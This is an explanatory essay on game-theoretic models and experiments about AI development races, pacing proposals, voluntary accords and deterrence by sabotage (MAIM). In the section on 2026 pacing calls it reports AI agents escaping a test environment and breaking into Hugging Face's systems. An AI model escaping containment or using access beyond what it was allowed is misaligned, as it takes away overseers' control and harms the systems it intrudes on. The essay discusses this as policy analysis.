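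In economics, preemption means that a firm moves early to forestall a rival. Fudenberg and colleagues studied it in 1983, as did Christopher Harris and John Vickers in 1985 and 1987. In an AI race with a shared hazard, a laggard that gave up would leave the leader time to be careful. But the laggard might also deploy what it had before making it safe.

### Deploying now or waiting until it is safer

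*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose understanding of a dangerous technology can rise through three levels. In each period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology, and then has a fixed chance of moving up a level. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race, but they are also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states, because the state understands them less well. At the third level, the technology is safe and always works. A disaster is worth −1 to each state, winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is enmity.

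As an invented example, suppose that both states are at the second level and could deploy an older version that has a 35 percent chance of winning, a 5 percent chance of disaster and a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing. If both wait, each has an even chance of reaching the third level first, so waiting is worth −*e*/2 to each, where *e* is enmity. With *e* at 0.5, waiting is worth −0.25. Deploying the older version once and then waiting is worth −0.05 − 0.6 × 0.25 = −0.20, so a state deploys. With *e* at 0.2, waiting is worth −0.10 and deploying is worth −0.11, so both wait. States switch from waiting to deploying when enmity rises above 0.25.

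A laggard has more reason to gamble, since it is less likely to reach the third level first. But it also knows less, so it runs a higher risk than the leader would with an equally powerful version. If enmity is high and the laggard's version works reasonably well, the laggard deploys, and catching up makes the race safer. If enmity is moderate or its version is poor, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with a new American weapon, but that Russia might.

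They also find that safety research can increase the danger. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and a cautious version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the riskiest version carries more than about a 20 percent risk, neither state deploys anything while one is behind, and both use the cautious version if they draw level. If the risk falls below about 17 percent, both states always deploy the riskiest version they can. Cutting that risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore makes the race more dangerous. Further cuts make it safer again, because the states are already taking the greatest risks available.

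These figures describe the safest equilibrium whenever there is more than one, so the states could do worse.

Stafford and colleagues use the atomic bomb as their historical example. Until the first test in 1945, physicists worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and fear of a German bomb was part of the reason for going ahead. However, that fear explains the project better than it explains the test, since Germany had surrendered two months before the test took place.

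### The "suicide region"

In Stafford and colleagues' model, states are more willing to wait if a disaster is much worse than losing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. Two states can deploy AGI, and the first to do so pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* the AGI is safe and worth *V* to the leader. Otherwise, it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. If the winner takes everything, the two states expect

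Leader: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is therefore better than following whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

If *p* is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, a state deploys when AGI is worth more than 12.5 but expects to gain only when it is worth more than 37.5. The paper calls the range between these values the suicide region. If AGI is worth 25, the leader expects −10 from deploying, but it deploys because it would expect −20 as the follower. Raising *D* to 1,000 leaves the lower limit at 12.5 and moves the upper one to 262.5.

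This result depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that if a state holds back, its rival deploys at the same moment and with the same chance of catastrophe. Suppose instead that the rival might also hold back, leaving both states with 0. With AGI worth 25 and *D* at 100, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 50 percent likely to deploy. With *D* at 1,000, that threshold rises to 95 percent. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter deployment if restraint has any chance of preventing it.

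The same assumption explains why the paper's conclusion differs from that of Abraham and colleagues, in whose RAND model a large enough danger can make restraint stable. Countries in the RAND model choose whether to race, while in this paper the race is already under way and each state assumes its rival will accelerate. The paper also contrasts AGI with nuclear war, where a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive.

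If the two states' projects are not equally safe, *D* no longer cancels. Suppose a state thinks its rival's AGI would be safe with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8. It now loses 30 by following, so deploying is better by 20 instead of 10, and a larger *D* would widen the difference. The states most worried about a catastrophe may then hurry the most. The paper attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

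The paper proposes sharing the prize as one remedy. In the example, giving the follower 40 percent of the value of a safe AGI would delay deployment until the two states together expected to gain. The paper also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that showed how bad a larger one could be, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

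In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in something like a warning shot. Amodei gave this as one of two reasons for pacing. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

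The incident led OpenAI to pause its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterward that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, Axios reported. He and Elon Musk later backed Amodei's call (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). This is some evidence against the prediction about warning shots, although a company loses less by calling for a general slowdown than by slowing down alone.

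The calls left open what pacing would involve. The July petition by AI company employees asked for the tools to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The think tank IFP considers the term "pacing" vague and proposes setting thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research, then moving computing power and staff to other work once a company crosses them. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

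In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed regulation but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. They model the conditions under which firms would slow down without any intervention.

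### A race against a rising safety threshold

Each of the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model chooses how fast to develop its capability, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The firms face a shared hazard only while at least one firm's capability is above the threshold, and the hazard can grow with the distance above it. A pause does not end the hazard immediately, because existing models remain too capable for the available safety measures.

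There is no finish line. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β, until a disaster ends both firms' profits. Suppose that the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, advancing at speed *g*, they stay safe and their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β). With a discount rate of *r*, each firm expects, per unit of its current profit,

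1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

If both race, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but the firms face the hazard. Let λ be the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual one. Each firm then expects

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is better for both rivals if λ is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β), the growth they give up by pacing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3, *g* is 0.5 and λ is 0.9, so pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.40 and racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345.

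The firms may race anyway. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead, at the threshold, and its rival races no matter what. The leader can avoid the hazard by slowing to speed *g* until the rival catches up, but it then gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth. This loss is larger than before because the rival does not slow down in return. Slowing down is worthwhile only if λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α. The two cutoffs produce three regions.

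| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

When λ is 0.9, the example falls in the middle region, which resembles a coordination game. If the leader expects its rival to keep racing after catching up, it races at once, because racing is worth 0.345 and slowing down is worth 0.340. If it expects the rival to pace instead, it slows down.

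Faster safety progress favours pacing. For example, if the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.8, and mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety progress does not always have this effect when the hazard starts at zero and grows with the distance above the threshold. If safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm, the firm never gets far above the threshold, so racing may remain an equilibrium.

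Firms can also wait too long to slow down. When capability is far above the threshold, they would need a long pause, during which they would lose growth and still face the hazard, so they may prefer to keep racing.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which each firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay. A firm that secretly races while its rival goes slowly can build a lead before the rival responds. The rival races once it finds out, but the first firm keeps its lead.

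Suppose that the hazard above the threshold is again a constant 0.9 and the other numbers are unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then implies that pacing can hold if the delay is no longer than about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is the time in which two racing firms' profits would grow 2.7-fold. With a delay of 0.61 units, the cheat would be earning about 2.5 times as much as its rival by the time both were racing. The length of the delay makes no difference in the regions where only racing or only pacing is an equilibrium. Pacing fails in the first region and can hold in the second.

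The first step in Amodei's plan could shorten the delay. He wants every leading AI company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Fudenberg and Koh mention such evaluators as a way for firms to reveal their internal progress. In the one-shot models, knowing a rival's capability could make a race more dangerous because a developer could use that knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. In models where rivals can change speed over time, a firm can also use it to punish cheating.

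### Three reasons to hurry

In Gan's model, three laboratories compete for a prize. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps that share fixed until it has built AI that surpasses human scientists. Going more slowly leaves more time for safety research, but a laboratory has three reasons to hurry. It values profits more if they come sooner, it bears only part of the danger it creates, and arriving early improves its chances of winning the prize.

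Gan calculates how much safer the race must become for a laboratory to accept a month's delay. A common rule delays all three laboratories equally, so nobody's chance of winning changes. The only loss comes from receiving profits a month later, which reduces their value by 0.25 percent at Gan's discount rate. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the total hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, by at least 0.0025.

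A laboratory that delays alone also loses a further 2.5 percent because it becomes less likely to win, which brings its total loss to 2.75 percent, or 0.0275. The laboratory counts only a third of the reduction in hazard, because the other two receive the rest of the benefit, so it accepts the delay only if the total hazard falls by at least three times its loss, about 0.083. This is 33 times the reduction required under a common rule.

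The table shows what happens when Gan removes these forces.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50 percent | 18 | 75 percent |
| Each laboratory counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1 percent | 37 | 33 percent |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33 percent | 55 | 12 percent |
| Common rule | 0.06 percent | 69 | 6 percent |

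Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months in the second row. Even 0.06 percent is enough to finish in under six years, because Gan assumes each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months.

How much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize depends on whether laboratories already count all the hazard from their own research. Removing the contest lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from a common rule, but by only 27 points if laboratories already count that hazard. The contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects, so no single percentage describes the contest's contribution. Averaged over the two orders in which they can be removed, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if Gan starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. Gan chose the contest's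 strength, so none of these figures measures how strong it is in reality.

### Why one laboratory's restraint does little

If one of Gan's laboratories cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, because they are still racing each other. Either rival could still cause a catastrophe that harms all three, so the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would bring. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, since each could gain by breaking it.

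Restraint might achieve more if Gan's laboratories could adjust their speed in response to each other during the race, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms can. In the middle region, this may sustain pacing without a rule. The models' results on voluntary restraint therefore differ partly because of what a laboratory can observe in each model and how quickly it can react.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to make sure they work, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

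In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because a laboratory still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits could still reduce the danger if they led laboratories to do more safety research. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing laboratories would put the rest into capability research, leaving nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same share devoted to safety.

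Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. If it produced 25 percent more knowledge, the probability would fall to 63 percent if the laboratories kept the same speed. Because they would speed up, it would fall only to 66 percent. As in Stafford and colleagues' model, the laboratories offset part of the safety improvement by taking more risk, but here the race still becomes safer overall.

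Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the accord could also make pacing easier to sustain if auditors told rivals how far each company's internal models had advanced. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results.

A common rule on speed would be harder to arrange. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Another objection is that rules protect established firms. Gan's common rule would delay all three laboratories equally, leaving their order unchanged. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader that slows down loses its lead because the follower races until it catches up. Neither model includes a firm that might enter the race later, so neither can show whether a rule would keep newcomers out.

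## Evolutionary models and laboratory experiments

In the models described so far, developers work out their best response to one another. In evolutionary game theory, players instead follow simple rules and copy others who are doing well, so choices spread or die out depending on how well they have worked.

In the usual version, a player compares its payoff with a randomly chosen player's and copies that player's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much more the other player earns and β is how closely players attend to payoffs. If β is 0.1, a player copies someone who earns 10 more with probability 0.73 and someone who earns 10 less with probability 0.27. Players also occasionally choose a strategy at random, so no strategy disappears permanently.

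### A race of many steps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who race in pairs to complete *W* steps. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays for its precautions, while an unsafe developer completes *s* steps per round (*s* > 1) and pays nothing. The faster developer takes the whole prize, and equally fast developers share it. Developers also earn some income from products each round. With probability *p*, an unsafe developer suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Payoffs are averaged per round, so a prize won in two thirds of the time counts for 1.5 times as much.

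In a short race, the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way. In one of their examples, the prize is 10,000, *W* is 100 and *s* is 1.5. If we ignore the other income and the cost of precautions, the developers earn the following amounts per round.

| Risk of a setback | Both safe | One unsafe | Both unsafe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 50 each | 120 for that developer, 0 for the safe one | 60 each | Unsafe development |
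| 60 percent | 50 each | 60 for that developer, 0 for the safe one | 30 each | Unsafe development |
| 70 percent | 50 each | 45 for that developer, 0 for the safe one | 22.5 each | Usually unsafe development |
| 90 percent | 50 each | 15 for that developer, 0 for the safe one | 7.5 each | Usually safe development |

At 20 percent, unsafe development spreads and developers earn more than they would if all developed safely, so requiring safety would lower each developer's payoff by 10 per round. Developers face a prisoner's dilemma at 60 percent and a coordination game at 70 and 90 percent.

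In a coordination game, imitation favours one of the two equilibria. If the risk is 70 percent and the population is split evenly between safe and unsafe developers, the safe ones get an average payoff of 25 and the unsafe ones about 34, so unsafe development spreads. Safety would spread only if more than 82 percent of developers were already safe. At a risk of 90 percent, that threshold would fall to 18 percent.

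In general, unsafe development leaves all developers worse off in a short race if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but imitation favours safety only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues think regulation is needed when *p* is between them. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the careful ones.

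Their model also includes inspections, but a developer caught being unsafe loses only that round's income. In a short race, this loss is small compared with the prize.

### When compelling safety costs too much

The finding that compulsory safety can do harm depends on how welfare is measured. Han and colleagues use the developers' average payoff per round, which leaves out users and the rest of the world and rewards speed for its own sake. Rewarding speed makes sense if the winner can go straight on to another race, but less so for a prize like AGI that can be won only once. If welfare is instead the total payoff from the race, two safe developers in the example get 5,000 each and two unsafe ones get 5,000 × (1 − *p*) each. Unsafe development is then never better for both, apart from the small saving on precautions, and the dilemma exists at every risk up to 67 percent.

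In a very long race, the prize matters little compared with income from products. With Han and colleagues' values and no inspections, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 × (1 − *p*), so both are better off unsafe if *p* is below 50 percent. But a conditional developer, which starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, tends to displace unsafe ones once *p* is above 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, developers are therefore more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking.

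This conclusion is fragile because the model's formula assigns no risk of a setback to a conditional developer that meets an unsafe rival, even though that developer has also been unsafe since the second round. If it bore the same risk as its rival, the 25 percent threshold would rise to 50 percent and the problem would disappear. The same happens in the model's extension in which a setback ruins both developers.

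Copying a rival does not help in a short race, because the developer that copies falls behind in the first round and never catches up. By the time it retaliates, it is too late to win the prize.

### Unequal connections

In the basic model, any developer can race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on a network, where each one races against and copies only its neighbours. The results barely change if every developer has the same number of neighbours. But in a scale-free network, where most developers have few connections and a few hubs have very many, unsafe development becomes much less common in short races. Regulation is still needed for some levels of risk.

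Hubs matter because a developer's payoffs from all its races add up, so a successful hub gets a much higher total than its neighbours, who then copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, most of the effect vanished. They also made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In long races, converting only the largest hub, one developer in a thousand, usually led the whole population to develop safely, even where unsafe development would have given everyone a higher payoff.

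Modelling developers as a population of 100 to 1,000 that copy one another may be reasonable for the many companies that build products with AI, but it fits the half-dozen frontier laboratories poorly, because they have few rivals to copy and no long record of who has done well.

The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social context. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) adds some of that context by simulating users who can learn about developers' misdeeds from the press. Fear of damage to their reputation can make developers act more safely, but not if the reporting is unreliable or if news or safety costs too much.

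### People in an AI race

Han and Elias Fernández Domingos later tested a version of the race on people. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test on the rules.

Each participant played a company competing against one other participant. In every round, both chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. They also earned 1 unit each per round if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the safe player earned 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average and neither player knew which would be the last. Whoever was ahead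 at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback, in which case they lost everything they had earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the maximum risk for that version of the game multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who was unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent risk. Participants could see their rival's past moves, progress and accumulated risk.

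The table gives the expected earnings of players who make the same choice in every round, followed by what participants did from the second round on.

| | Maximum risk 10 percent | Maximum risk 60 percent | Maximum risk 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| One always unsafe | 109 for that player, 5 for the safe one | 49 for that player, 5 for the safe one | 12 for that player, 5 for the safe one |
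| Both always unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |
| Share of choices that were unsafe | 64 percent | 56 percent | 56 percent |

Always playing safe is easy to beat, though. One unsafe move puts a player half a step ahead, and in a nine-round race the risk of a setback from that move is only 10 percent, even in the most dangerous version. Some unsafe play therefore made sense at every level of risk.

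### The hypotheses that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected less unsafe play when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices. But unsafe play was the same at both levels, and participants who had picked riskier gambles beforehand were no more likely to develop unsafely.

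The first failure counts against the evolutionary model. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, both versions are coordination games, but in an evenly split population unsafe play earns more at 60 percent risk and safe play earns much more at 90 percent. A fuller model with conditional strategies also predicts a sharp change. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed that model in *Humans Are More Diverse* and reported that its main setting implies unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three risk levels. Fernández Domingos and Han got closer to the data by lowering β to 0.01, where a player copies someone earning 50 units more only 62 percent of the time. That much noise moves the predictions at every risk level toward the middle, so the better fit is weak support for the model.

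The experiment does not really test imitation. Each participant played one race and never saw how other pairs had fared, so participants could not copy strategies that had worked for others.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version after seeing the first results, because a revised model predicted a clearer difference there. Unsafe play was higher, at 64 percent. But they ran the versions on different dates, and 69 percent of participants in the new version were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics. In this version, mutual unsafe play also pays slightly more than mutual safety, so the extra risk-taking was not a failure to cooperate.

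### What the exploratory results are worth

After their main predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants tended to copy their rival's last move. If a participant who had just played safe would choose unsafe development 50 percent of the time after a safe move by the rival, their fullest regression implies a rate of 65 percent after an unsafe move.

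Relative position also seemed to matter, but the evidence is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played safe, being a step further ahead lowered the chance of an unsafe choice from, say, 50 to 43 percent. After a participant's own unsafe move, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. The first effect is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and is no longer significant (*p* = 0.11) if the regression leaves out each participant's opening move.

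These results are exploratory, meaning that the researchers chose what to test after seeing the data. When there is no real effect, a test still gives a *p*-value below 0.05 about one time in twenty, so twenty independent tests have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one such result. The reaction to the rival's last move (*p* = 0.002) would remain significant after correcting for a fair number of extra tests, but the effect of position would not.

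The result also depends on the choice of statistical model. The type preregistered for studying risk attitudes gives each pair of players its own baseline. In that model, an unsafe move by the rival raises a player's chance of moving unsafely from 50 to only 57 percent, and the effect narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057). The model may be too strict, since the baseline could absorb some of the influence that the two players had on each other early on.

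This is close to a Granger test of the action-reaction hypothesis, with far better data than military budgets provide. It has the same weakness, because a rival's last move is partly a response to everything before it. An experiment could avoid this by pairing people with a computer that chose its moves at random. Until someone does that, the result is a good hypothesis about how people behave in such a race.

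### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often players chose unsafe development in the first five rounds, across all three levels of risk.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 percent |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 percent |
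| People | 56 percent |
| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83 percent |

Most of the models also behaved far more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the races by sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. The human participants produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two. It was unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is closer to the theory than anything people did. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average almost exactly but barely reacted to its rival's last move, so quite different behaviour can produce similar averages.

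Telling a model to adopt the most risk-seeking character rather than the least raised its unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In people, measured attitudes to risk made no difference to unsafe play. The two results aren't really comparable, because the prompt told the model how to play, while people's attitudes were measured by their choices among gambles.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, an older, small model, which recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. These scores are weak evidence about Claude Opus 5. The results do show that a researcher who used language models to stand in for laboratories could get a reckless or a careful race depending on the model chosen.

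### Rockets and fear

Players in the AI race gain something by being unsafe. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) studied whether people arm and attack even when they gain nothing by it. Two players earned money from lotteries over twelve rounds. In each round, either player could buy a "rocket" for one Australian dollar and pay $1.50 to strike. A strike by the player with more rockets wiped out the other's lottery winnings and 90 percent of any future ones. If both had the same number of rockets, a strike ruined both players. A player who struck with fewer rockets than the other was the only one ruined.

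Rockets earn nothing and strikes cost money, so players who care only about their own earnings, and expect the same of others, should never buy rockets or strike, but participants did both. In Abbink and de Haan's earlier version, which had no rockets, up to 80 percent of participants struck. Fear is the most likely explanation, since striking first protected a player from being struck. Schelling imagined the same fear in the householder and the burglar.

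Strikes were much rarer when players could not see each other's rockets, although players bought about as many rockets as before. An attacker that might be behind risks destroying itself. Giving one player a head start of half a rocket made strikes far more common, because the two players could never be equal. Letting players earn their money by trading with each other reduced conflict but did not necessarily stop them from arming.

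Secrecy does harm in Fudenberg and Koh's model because it hides cheating, but it helps in the rocket game because it hides weakness from a rival who might attack. A laboratory that fears sabotage therefore has a reason to want secrecy, while one that wants an agreement on pacing has a reason to want openness.

Other experiments have varied the consequences of conflict or the information available to players. In *The Costs of Conflict*, players cooperated nearly a third more when the destruction from a conflict depended on how heavily they had armed than when it did not. In *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, Pilisuk (1984) let players of a modified prisoner's dilemma ask to inspect each other's arms, and examined how they used these requests to communicate their intentions.

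### From participants to laboratories

In a survey of conflict experiments, Abbink explains that researchers in a laboratory can change one factor and hold the rest constant, which historians of arms races cannot do, but that people may behave differently in an artificial setting.

The £2 prize is a weakness of the AI experiment. Someone with so little to lose may take a 50 percent risk for fun or out of curiosity, while the head of a company would not. But higher stakes could also encourage risk-taking, since a company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second has a stronger reason to gamble. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger, so its 56 percent figure can't be used to estimate how often a real developer would cut corners.

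Making the risk private changes the game more deeply. A player who finished second kept its small earnings and could not suffer a setback, however unsafe it had been. Staying slightly behind therefore protected a player, which is partly why conditional safety is the only equilibrium in the evolutionary model with a maximum risk of 90 percent. Coming second gives no protection from a shared hazard, but a player facing one might hold back for the other's sake, or might neglect the other's losses as Gan's laboratories do. A version of the experiment with a shared setback would be easy to run and more relevant to AI.

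Participants also decided alone, anonymously and without talking, whereas AI laboratories have boards, safety staff and lawyers, and can negotiate in public or lobby for a common rule. Role-played crises can include some of these features, and sometimes the kinds of people who would make the decisions, but they give researchers much less control.

The result most likely to carry over is the tendency to follow a rival's last move, because it resembles the reciprocity seen in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. But participants saw each of their rival's moves as soon as both had chosen. An AI laboratory sees a rival's product releases but rarely how much safety testing came before them, so it may react to recklessness that it has wrongly assumed.

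## Schelling's informal reasoning compared with formal models

A laboratory that wrongly assumes its rival is reckless is reacting to the kind of belief that much of Schelling's work was about. He used little algebra, and usually took a small situation and asked what each person expected the other to expect. Many writers on AI strategy reason in the same way, so one can compare informal and formal answers to the question of whether the threat of sabotage would make a race to superintelligence safer.

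### Commitment and focal points

A commitment is a step that removes some of a player's own options, so that others have to adapt. In one of Schelling's examples, retold in *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, two parachutists land far apart in the mountains and need to meet. With two working radios, they would agree on a convenient point between them. But one radio can transmit and not receive, so its owner announces a position and waits there, and the other parachutist has to do all the climbing. A parachutist could therefore gain by breaking their own receiver on purpose. But if both did so, each would wait on a different hill.

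A focal point is an outcome that people settle on because each expects the other to expect it. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City with no agreed place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Terminal, and nearly all chose noon. He thought limits in war worked similarly. Both sides in the Second World War could recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much and where.

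### Fear and risk

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) describes a householder and a burglar who may shoot only because each fears that the other is about to. He asked whether this could happen between two rational players, with a small initial chance of attack growing through a "multiplier" as each side's fear increased the other's.

The fear of surprise attack can also reverse the usual case for disarmament. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling imagined a country that can retaliate only if at least 100 of its missiles survive a first strike. Each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at.

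| Missiles the country has | Missiles an attacker needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over 200 | 1 to 1 |
| 400 | Just over 800 | 2 to 1 |
| 800 | Just over 2,400 | 3 to 1 |

If a treaty limited each side to 200 missiles, either could disarm the other by hiding a few extra. A limit of 800 would be much safer. In Fearon's formal model of arming, agreements to stay below the stable level of arms similarly fail.

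Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" addresses threats too disastrous to carry out deliberately. Nobody believes a person in a rowing boat who threatens to drown both passengers unless the other one rows. Rocking the boat, so that it might tip over, is more persuasive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other passenger loses 1 by rowing, the person making the threat gains 5 from being rowed, and each loses 100 by drowning. Rocking the boat with a 2 percent chance of tipping it gives each an expected loss of 2. The person making the threat can accept that for a gain of 5, while the other would rather row and lose 1.

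### Deterring a dash to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) applied deterrence to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even be able to disable their nuclear forces.
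2. Rivals could not trust a promise not to use this power. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI.
3. Rivals are able to stop such a project, because advanced AI depends on enormous data centres, poorly secured laboratories and a fragile supply of chips.
4. They would therefore sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. They might begin with covert interference, then move up to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.
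5. Each state expects this, so it does not make the bid.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear power will strike first because the other could still destroy it in return. The resemblance is limited because a MAIM attack comes before the rival finishes its project and is not retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. They see it as a way to gain some years until states can verify each other's restraint.

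The proposal also includes steps to make the threats less dangerous. States would discuss in advance what they would attack and how, build data centres far from cities, accept inspections and avoid hardening their projects against sabotage. A state that leaves its data centres exposed gives up some of its ability to make a dash, which is a commitment like the parachutist's. In a 1960 essay reprinted as *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), Schelling argued that a country could improve its own military position by cooperating with its enemies.

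*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives three precedents for this kind of sabotage: the US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. In each case, the attacker was much stronger than its target or already at war with it, so the precedents are weak evidence of what the United States and China would do to each other.

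### Red lines, visibility and attribution

AI improves gradually, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks proposes a red line at "intelligence recursion", when a large fleet of AIs does AI research with no human help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is the last possible moment to react, and suggests earlier lines based on chip production or large concentrations of computing power.

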